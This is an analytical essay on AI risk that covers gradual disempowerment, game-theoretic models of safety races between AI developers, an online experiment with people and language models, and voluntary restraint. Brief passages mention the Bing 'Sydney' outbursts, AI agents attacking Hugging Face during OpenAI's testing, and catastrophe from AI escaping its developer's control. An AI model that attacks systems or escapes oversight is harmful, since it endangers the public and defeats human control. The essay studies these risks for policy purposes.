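Culture depends on people to spread it, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. This has limited how harmful ideologies can become. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so a destructive idea could spread without a healthy human community to sustain it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when people widely shared the outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. The transcripts entered later training data, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

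States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that needed educated workers and willing armies had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, and a state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

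Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not correct one another, because a remedy in one can move the problem to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying for rules that let them automate further. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

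### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The most direct published criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that the feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse. In them, people watch society slide towards catastrophe without seriously opposing it, which he finds implausible because societies have often fought over new technology. He expects movements against AI, countermovements, and countries taking different paths, any of which could slow or reverse the trend.

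Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that it weakens as companies and states gain wealth, influence over opinion and surveillance capacity. Timing therefore matters, because workers who can still strike and voters who can still change the government have more power now than they would after automation. Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. This is not very reassuring, though, because he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social rupture.

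Another difficulty is that if people own aligned AI systems, the profits still go to people. Most of humanity might lose its influence to a small group of shareholders, which would be a grave political failure but would leave some humans in charge. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the owners would also hand over their decisions to AI, because it would act too quickly and on too large a scale for them to supervise. This returns to the dispute between Critch and Christiano over whether a system still counts as aligned if its owner cannot follow what it does.

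The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy. Its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. Rich democracies might keep theirs for the same reason, although Norway still needs its citizens to staff its offices and army.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, airline passengers choose a destination and leave the flying to the pilot, which works because they can choose another airline next time.

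*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Voters who let AI write most of their country's laws would not be permanently disempowered if they could still elect a government that stopped the practice. Automating the police and army is therefore more dangerous than automating offices, because a government that no longer needs human soldiers could ignore the election.

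## Why rivals cut safety in a race

A company may know which precautions its next model needs and be able to afford them, but skip some because a rival could get ahead while it takes them. If that happens often, the timing claim fails, because companies will not finish the safety work at the speed that competition sets. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races since at least 2013, and more recently they have paid people to play one. The results depend heavily on what winning is worth and what happens to the losers.

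### A leader and a runner-up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Bova and colleagues use the same model in their study of the windfall clause.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Between companies, enmity includes the profits a company loses when a rival wins, as well as dislike or distrust. OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival would lower enmity if OpenAI kept the promise.

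Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To win, it must choose a safety level just below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − D.

Undercutting pays when

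s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader therefore stays ahead only if its safety is at most D/e. Going lower would only raise its own risk of disaster, so it chooses exactly D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose full safety, the second team would get 0.5 by losing and almost 0.8 by undercutting, so it would undercut. When the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team gets about 0.2 either way and has no reason to undercut.

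Both teams do worse in the race than they would if a rule forced full safety on both. Under that rule, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the other team, instead of 0.4 and 0.2. The leader cannot get the better result by being careful on its own, because the second team would then win.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the precipice* also finds that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, which is usually smaller when more teams compete. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. With two teams, the average lead is 0.1 and the leader's safety averages 0.2. With five teams, the average lead is 0.05 and safety averages 0.1, so the chance of disaster rises from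 80% to 90%.

In the model, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another. If the same two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.3 in equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 70% instead of 80%. A team that cut its safety by 0.03 would raise its chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. Because winning is worth 0.15 more to it than losing (0.3 × 0.5), it would gain about 0.015. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut raises the risk of disaster by 3 percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.015. A team that can see the capability gap avoids this gamble because it knows how much safety it must give up to be certain of winning.

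This result suggests that public rankings of the most capable models, which customers find useful, may also help a company that is slightly behind work out how much it needs to cut safety. Because the result concerns knowledge of who is ahead, it is not an argument against publishing safety methods or accident reports.

### A race over many rounds

In the 2013 model each team makes one choice. The Anh Han and colleagues described a race with many rounds in *To regulate or not* (2020), so companies can react to what their rivals have just done. In every round, each company develops its technology safely or unsafely. An unsafe company moves faster by a factor s, and it avoids c, the cost of safety work. The companies also share a benefit b in proportion to their speed. If k of the N companies play safe, each safe company earns

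b / (k + s(N − k)) − c

in that round, and each unsafe one earns

s × b / (k + s(N − k)).

The company that gets furthest wins a much larger prize at the end, but unsafe development may cause a setback that wipes out its earnings.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play this game online. They set b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5, which gives these points per round:

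| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Players moved one step forward for a safe choice and one and a half for an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum, p, which Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

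### When safe play is stable

Consider first a player who must either always play safe or always play unsafe. Over an average race, the expected points are:

- 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 if both play safe
- (1 − p) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6 × (1 − p) for an unsafe player whose rival plays safe
- (1 − p) × (50 + 9 × 2) = 68 × (1 − p) if both play unsafe
- 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for a safe player whose rival plays unsafe

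Both players playing safe is an equilibrium when 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − p), so p must be at least 51.5%. Both playing unsafe is an equilibrium when 68 × (1 − p) is at least 5.4, so p must be at most 92.1%. Only unsafe play is therefore an equilibrium when p is below 51.5%, and only safe play is when p is above 92.1%. Between those values both are equilibria, and each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

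Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones once the maximum risk, p, exceeds about 13%. But when p is between 13% and 51.5%, each player still gains by switching to unsafe. Increasing the losses from an accident does not help until they are large enough to move p out of that range.

Safe play is even harder to sustain when players can react to each other. A player who chooses unsafe once and then copies the rival finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round race, that one unsafe choice carries a setback risk of 10% even when p is 90%, and the player earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han found that, with these strategies available, always playing safe was not an equilibrium at any of their three risk levels. At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria involved unsafe play throughout or from the start. At 90%, the only equilibrium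 was to start safe and then copy the rival. Two players who do this stay safe for the whole race, but only because each would respond to an unsafe move by playing unsafe too.

### What people did

About 340 people finished the experiment. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. At the 90% maximum, a winner who played like the average participant had about an even chance of losing everything.

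Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose unsafe in the race. The data supported neither prediction. People played least safely at 10%, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that condition after seeing the first results, and its participants came from a different mix of countries. The risk level had no significant effect in a regression that controls for nationality, age and similar differences.

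The paper's title comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. The clearest pattern was that people copied unsafe rivals. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played unsafe as if the rival had played safe. In another analysis, which let each pair have its own typical rate of unsafe play, this effect was about half as large and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

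The experiment provides stronger evidence that people match an unsafe rival than that they take risks because they are losing. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 26% lower for each step a player was ahead, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After making an unsafe move themselves, players were slightly more likely to make another if they were ahead.

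We can learn little from a £2 prize about how a chief executive would act with billions of dollars at stake. The rules also spared the player who came second any setback, but a company that loses an AI race has no such protection if the winner's system causes a catastrophe.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven AI models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54%.

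An average can hide very different ways of playing. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in the players' moves, which covered about 87% of the records. People used all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none. GPT-5-nano played 95% of its races in three mostly safe patterns. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%, so it responded to risk much more sharply than people did.

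Small changes in the instructions often mattered more than the rules of the race. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested two models in races with three, four and five players, and neither became steadily less safe as the number of players grew.

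It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, and they treat their results as exploratory. A company that asks an AI model whether to delay a release has reason to check whether rewording the question changes the answer.

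### What a month of delay is worth

In these games, a company chooses only between careful and careless development. A company can also reduce risk by slowing down, which gives safety researchers more time before the next, more dangerous model arrives. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a racing developer would accept it. The paper is a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, and its numbers describe an assumed scenario.

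Gan's race takes place during what the paper calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all of them.

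Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H) and e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which H falls if the whole industry takes a month longer. A racing developer accepts a month's delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The symbols have these meanings and baseline values:

- N is the number of developers, which is 3.
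- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. It measures how much less a payoff is worth for coming a month later.
- κ measures how much a head start helps a developer to become the market leader. At the baseline of 0.075, being a year ahead of a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by about 2.5.
- π is the prize for leadership as a share of the industry's total value at the end of the race, which is 50%. The developers keep the other half whoever leads.

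An example with three evenly matched developers, each with a one-third chance of the prize, shows where the formula comes from. Arriving a month earlier raises a developer's chance by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 1.5 times the developer's expected wealth, so the extra chance is worth 2.5% of that wealth. Getting paid a month sooner adds 0.25%, for a total gain of 2.75%.

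If the developer gives up that gain and slows down alone, the danger from its own models falls but the danger from its rivals' models does not. It therefore gets only a third of V in return. The delay is worth it only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%. Gan splits this figure into three parts:

- 0.25% a month for discounting
- 0.50% for the hazard externality, because the developer ignores what its speed does to its rivals' chances of survival
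- 7.5% for the contest over market leadership

A common rule limits every developer at once, so they all arrive together. Nobody gains or loses a place, and everyone gets the full reduction in danger. The industry as a whole then accepts another month whenever V is at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In the baseline, racing developers put half their computing power into capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that is best for the developers themselves, they would put only 0.06% into capability research, the period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. If the rule could extend the period by at most a year, the period would last 30 months and the chance would be 47%.

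The 18 months, the 75% and the half share of computing power are inputs to the model. Gan took the first two from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the third, and then chose κ so that racing developers would match them. The 7.5% attributed to the contest is therefore what remained after accounting for discounting and the externality, and nobody has measured it in the AI market. The model produces the 69 months and the 6%, but both depend on the same inputs.

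These results depend most on the assumption that the extra time is used for productive safety research. Gan set the usefulness of that research to match another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a strict safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. If the research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only mean living longer with dangerous models, and even the common rule would not slow the industry.

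As in *Racing to the Precipice*, adding competitors raises the risk of catastrophe. Two developers would take 27.7 months to finish, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would spend as much as they could on research and finish in 14.6 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe.

### Contest or externality

A government that wants to slow the race could reduce the prize for winning or make each developer take full account of the danger it creates. According to Gan, the case for each policy depends on which one the government adopts first.

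How much of the fall in risk comes from ending the contest depends on which change is made first. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Suppose the contest ends first, so that a head start no longer affects who wins. The chance falls to 12%, which is 91% of the full reduction. Suppose instead that each developer is first made to count all the hazard its research adds, including the danger to its rivals' businesses. The chance then falls to 33%, and ending the contest afterward provides only the remaining 39% of the reduction.

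The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every private gain from speed were three times as large, and that includes its gain from the contest. Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at racing speed instead of 75%:

| Share of the gap that the contest explains | 75% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
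| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The more dangerous AI is, the stronger the commercial reason a developer needs to keep racing. If the chance of catastrophe in a race at full speed is below about 12%, the model can explain why developers spend half their computing power on research without any contest between them, because impatience and the externality are enough. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not specific to a race at full speed, so the comparable figure in the model should be higher. Still, someone who thinks the danger is that low should be slower to blame the race for market leadership.

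### Publication, restraint and audits

Gan's most unexpected result is that if every developer published each discovery about capabilities immediately, they would all slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone forcing them to. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also speed up the whole industry, so each would face the full danger that its own work created.

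This seems to contradict the finding that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams with equal capabilities choose no safety, because cutting safety even slightly decides the winner. But teams in that model learn how strong their rivals are and can still pull ahead by cutting safety, while teams in Gan's model give their rivals whatever would have put them ahead.

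No real company publishes all its research immediately, because a delay of a few months gives it a head start, and so does any research it keeps private. Gan's model also leaves out the help that publication would give foreign rivals. It doesn't count the harm criminals could do with published methods either, because the danger in the model comes from AI that escapes its developer's control.

Gan finds that restraint by a single developer helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The other two slow down a little because, with one fewer serious competitor, each already expects to win more and gains less from extending its lead.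 If the prize were small enough, some restraint by one developer would make the others speed up. On these numbers, Anthropic's six-week delay would do little by itself, although the model leaves out the possibility that a delay persuades rivals or governments to act.

Audits do not reduce the reward for speed either. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit. If the audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Developers would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, because moving fast would be less dangerous. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

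If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the chance would fall to 63% at the old pace, but developers would speed up and bring it back up to 66%. A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a very large improvement, so Gan's figures support keeping audits and adding a speed limit.

### What the models leave out

Customers hardly appear in any of these models. In Gan's model, a developer gains nothing from the computing power it uses to serve customers, although real developers need the revenue from customers to pay for research. In the other two models, being careful only slows a company down. But if customers leave after accidents, a careful company keeps more of its revenue and can spend it on research, which makes up for some of the lost speed.

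Suppose we change the 2013 model so that revenue from customers who value reliability restores half the speed lost to safety. The runner-up must then give up twice as much safety to overtake the leader, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to 2D/e. With a lead (D) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. But customers can reward only the safety they can see, so a company would still have the original incentive to skip precautions against a failure that no customer has encountered yet.

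The size of the prize is uncertain too. All three models give the winner a lasting reward, but the OpenRouter figures suggest that a lead among business customers can fade soon after a launch. If leads are usually that short, each is worth less, although companies may then face one race after another. Gan's model also has developers fix their pace at the start, without responding to one another, whereas a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh lets two firms adjust their speed as they go.

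Finally, the models assume that competitors agree about the danger, but real companies disagree. If three developers honestly estimate the risk of releasing a similar AI model at 1%, 5% and 20%, the one with the 1% estimate is likely to release first, even if the true figure is 20%.

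## When rivals hold back without being forced

A company that expects its rivals to be careful may choose to be careful too, depending on how much it would gain by cutting back on safety when they don't.

The press often assumes that a company gains a lot by cutting safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by cutting safety whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both were careful. The table gives one company's payoffs, in illustrative numbers.

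| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Cuts safety | 4 | 1 |

Both companies cut safety and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

The other game is the stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, a company does best by being careful if its rival is careful too, perhaps because a shortcut could cause a disaster that ruins both.

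| Stag hunt | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Cuts safety | 3 | 1 |

If both companies are careful, or both are careless, neither gains by changing alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it expects 4p from being careful and 3p + (1 − p) from cutting safety, so being careful is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting safety is better whatever the value of p.

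Company leaders sometimes talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Amodei's preference fits either game, since companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to be careful. Hassabis's answer fits only the stag hunt, if he meant it, but a company that planned to keep racing would also have a reason to say such things.

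### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five factors that favour cooperation. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they meant keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, which companies can do while competing on everything else. The factors are:

- high trust: each company thinks the other will probably be careful
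- shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful
- low exposure: a careful company loses little if its rival cuts safety
- low advantage: a company gains little by cutting safety while its rival is careful
- shared downside: both lose a lot if both cut safety

Small changes in the payoffs can greatly affect whether companies are careful. In the stag hunt above, if a careful company with a careless rival got 0.5 instead of 0, it would need only a one-in-three chance of its rival being careful to justify being careful itself. Customers could have an even larger effect. If they moved 1.5 points' worth of business from a careless company to a careful one in the prisoner's dilemma, the careless company would get 2.5 instead of 4 and the careful one 1.5 instead of 0, so being careful would be best whatever the rival did. But customers can reward only the precautions they can see.

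Repetition helps too. Suppose the companies play the prisoner's dilemma for five rounds on average, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. A company can cut safety every time, or it can be careful until its rival cuts safety and then cut safety for good. Its expected totals are:

| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Rival is careful until crossed | Rival always cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
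| Careful until crossed | 15 | 4 |
| Always cuts safety | 8 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues make the same point in general terms, but warn that very rapid progress in AI could bring the companies closer to playing a single round. A company that gets years ahead has little to fear from its rivals' response. Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because each then gains more by not cooperating.

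Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose penalties. Its success may therefore depend on government enforcement as well as voluntary cooperation.

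### Whether "race" describes the payoffs

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who call AI an arms race have often not checked whether racing would benefit the racers. In her simplest game, building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then added a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each side ten. Your payoffs are:

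| Chance of doom if anyone builds | Neither builds | Only you build | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If building carries no danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each side should build regardless of what the other does. If building is certain to end in disaster, neither side should ever build. If the chance of disaster is 50%, each side should do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt.

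With her numbers, the boundaries are 45% and 90%. If the chance of doom is q, building alone yields 9 − 20q, which beats the 0 from mutual restraint only when q is below 45%. If the rival builds, joining in yields −1 − 10q, which beats the −10 from holding back as long as q is below 90%.

Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead, the lower boundary falls to about 8%, but the upper one stays at 90%. Once the rival is building, the chance of extinction is the same whether or not you build too, so treating extinction as worse gives you no extra reason to hold back. A player who fears extinction much more than losing should therefore be very willing to join a mutual halt but still unwilling to halt alone.

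This depends on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. Grace wrote in TIME that the real game depends partly on whether that is true, and also on how much safety a slower pace adds and how far one side's safety work protects everyone. In another of her models, each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and half of your safety work also helps your rival. She found a case where unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts no effort into safety, yet your best choice is to put all your effort into safety and let the rival win.

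Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that citing companies' racing as evidence against the tables confuses behaviour with incentives. Several cities might compete to drag the biggest wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy soldiers, so the competition doesn't show that winning would benefit them.

Grace also pointed to valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including human cloning and some genetic engineering. Many of her examples involve regulators or criminal law, so they are better evidence that countries can converge on caution than that companies will choose it. The closest example to voluntary restraint is the moratorium that recombinant DNA researchers organised in the 1970s, but they were not competing for customers.

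### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Grace's players choose once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed at any moment. The model works as follows:

1. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed.
2. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.
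3. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which disaster arrives. Disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
4. A firm's profit grows at rate a for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at rate b for each unit of its rival's, with a greater than b.

Pacing means keeping level with the threshold by developing at speed g. If g = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, with time measured in years, profits grow by about 10% a year (0.3 − 0.2) when both firms race and half as fast, by about 5%, when both pace. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth but risks losing everything, and it is not worth the risk if the hazard is above 5% a year.

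The general result follows from the value of a growing income. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits and h the hazard above the threshold. For two firms that start level at the threshold, each dollar of current annual profit makes the future worth

- 1 / (r − g(a − b)) if both pace
- 1 / (r − (a − b) + h) if both race.

Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

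h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

With the numbers above, this is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the hazard increases as the gap between capability and safety grows, h is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

### Why racing can persist

That comparison assumes both firms slow down together. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)a, or 0.15, of annual profit growth. If its rival also slows, the firm gets back (1 − g)b, or 0.10, because a slower rival takes less of its business, so its net loss is 0.05. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two losses, 0.05 and 0.15, divide the possibilities into three regions.

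| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Once the two firms are level at the threshold, they pace together. But if capability is already far above the threshold, they keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety.

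Suppose the hazard is 0.10 and the discount rate is 20%. Pacing together is worth 6.7 times current annual profit and racing together is worth 5 times, so both firms prefer pacing together. But a firm that expects its rival to race no matter what will race too. If the firms are level, slowing down alone removes no danger, because the rival crosses the threshold anyway. A leader can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up, but that avoids a hazard of 0.10 at a cost of 0.15. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, which uses different numbers, a leader that tries this earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

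The threat of a race can also hold the firms back. Each firm can pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever once either stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works whenever both firms are better off pacing than racing, provided the hazard stays low enough for the threat to be believable.

Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower boundary falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the upper one from 0.15 to 0.06, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.10. Lowering the hazard of being above the threshold makes racing more attractive, much as audits do in Gan's model.

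### What a firm can hide

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In reality, a company may use an AI model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm can race in secret during the lag, and by the time its rival finds out and responds, the firm has a lead the rival cannot close.

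With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.10, pacing can be sustained if the lag is at most about four years. At a hazard of 0.06, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal research, because a firm has less to gain from racing if it cannot do so in secret.

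In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous, but the teams chose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use that information to punish a rival that speeds up.

The version with a lag assumes that a model earns money and creates danger only after deployment. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. If hidden models are themselves dangerous, secrecy does more harm than these figures indicate.

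### The race to the top

A race to the top is a contest in which one company's safer practice pushes its rivals to copy it. Gan estimates that restraint by a single developer achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, so much of the benefit depends on rivals copying it.

Rivals hold back partly for commercial reasons. A company adopts a precaution and shows that it can still make money. Customers, job applicants and officials then ask its rivals why they have not done the same, and the rivals copy it to avoid losing business, staff or goodwill. Governments may later make the practice a legal requirement, which also covers companies that never faced this pressure.

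Anthropic is the main advocate of this idea. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes Amodei's hope that the way the company competes can start such a race. His main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic published the first such policy and that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months, but that Anthropic sometimes follows others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

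The timing fits Amodei's account but does not show that rivals copied Anthropic. *Two Anthropics*, a commentator's essay, points out that companies facing similar problems may have adopted similar policies independently. It also argues that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to have any influence, and that rivals become less willing to copy it as it takes more of their revenue.

The evidence would be stronger if a company gave up a profitable launch to take a precaution soon after a competitor had done the same, and cited pressure from customers or staff as the reason. A published policy is weaker evidence because writing one takes little effort. If rivals copied such policies but dropped the expensive parts whenever competition intensified, that would count against the claim.

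Anthropic's original policy included a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, the company replaced it with a third version that relies less on fixed commitments (Anthropic, 2026). If rivals had been strict because they were following Anthropic's example, their policies should now loosen too, and if they don't, the rivals probably had their own reasons for being strict.

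### When restraint can last

Voluntary restraint is most likely to last when there are few companies, each can see what the others are doing, they have time to respond, and they agree about the danger.

The number of firms matters because one defector can spoil the arrangement. Suppose a company thinks each rival is 90% likely to be careful, independently of the others. With one rival, that is well above the one-half chance needed in the stag hunt above. With six, the chance that all are careful is 53%, barely above that threshold. Good information can sometimes make up for this. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, the main limit on how far two firms will race also holds for more firms, provided everyone sees at once when a firm stops and knows that the others are rational.

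If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to respond in time. The same happens when each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, no matter how quickly it would learn of a stop.

Agreement about the danger may be the hardest condition to meet, though accidents can help produce it. According to Axios, Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that companies might have to pace AI development. But a company that sees the same evidence and still doubts the danger doesn't have that reason to slow down. Askell and colleagues warned that such a company also makes its more cautious rivals less willing to cooperate.

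In the two-firm example, suppose one company estimates the hazard at 10% a year and the other at 3%. The 3% company thinks racing is better even if both could agree to pace, so the threat of a race will not deter it. The 10% company would gladly pace with a willing partner. But against a rival that will race regardless, it would slow down only if it were in the lead and put the hazard above 15%, so it races too.

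## What competing companies have done about safety

If the racing models are right about rivalry, AI developers will lower their safeguards when competitors advance, refuse to give up much time or revenue for safety, and fail to agree on limits even when they say they want them. What companies have done since 2023 allows a rough check of each prediction.

### Promises that depend on rivals

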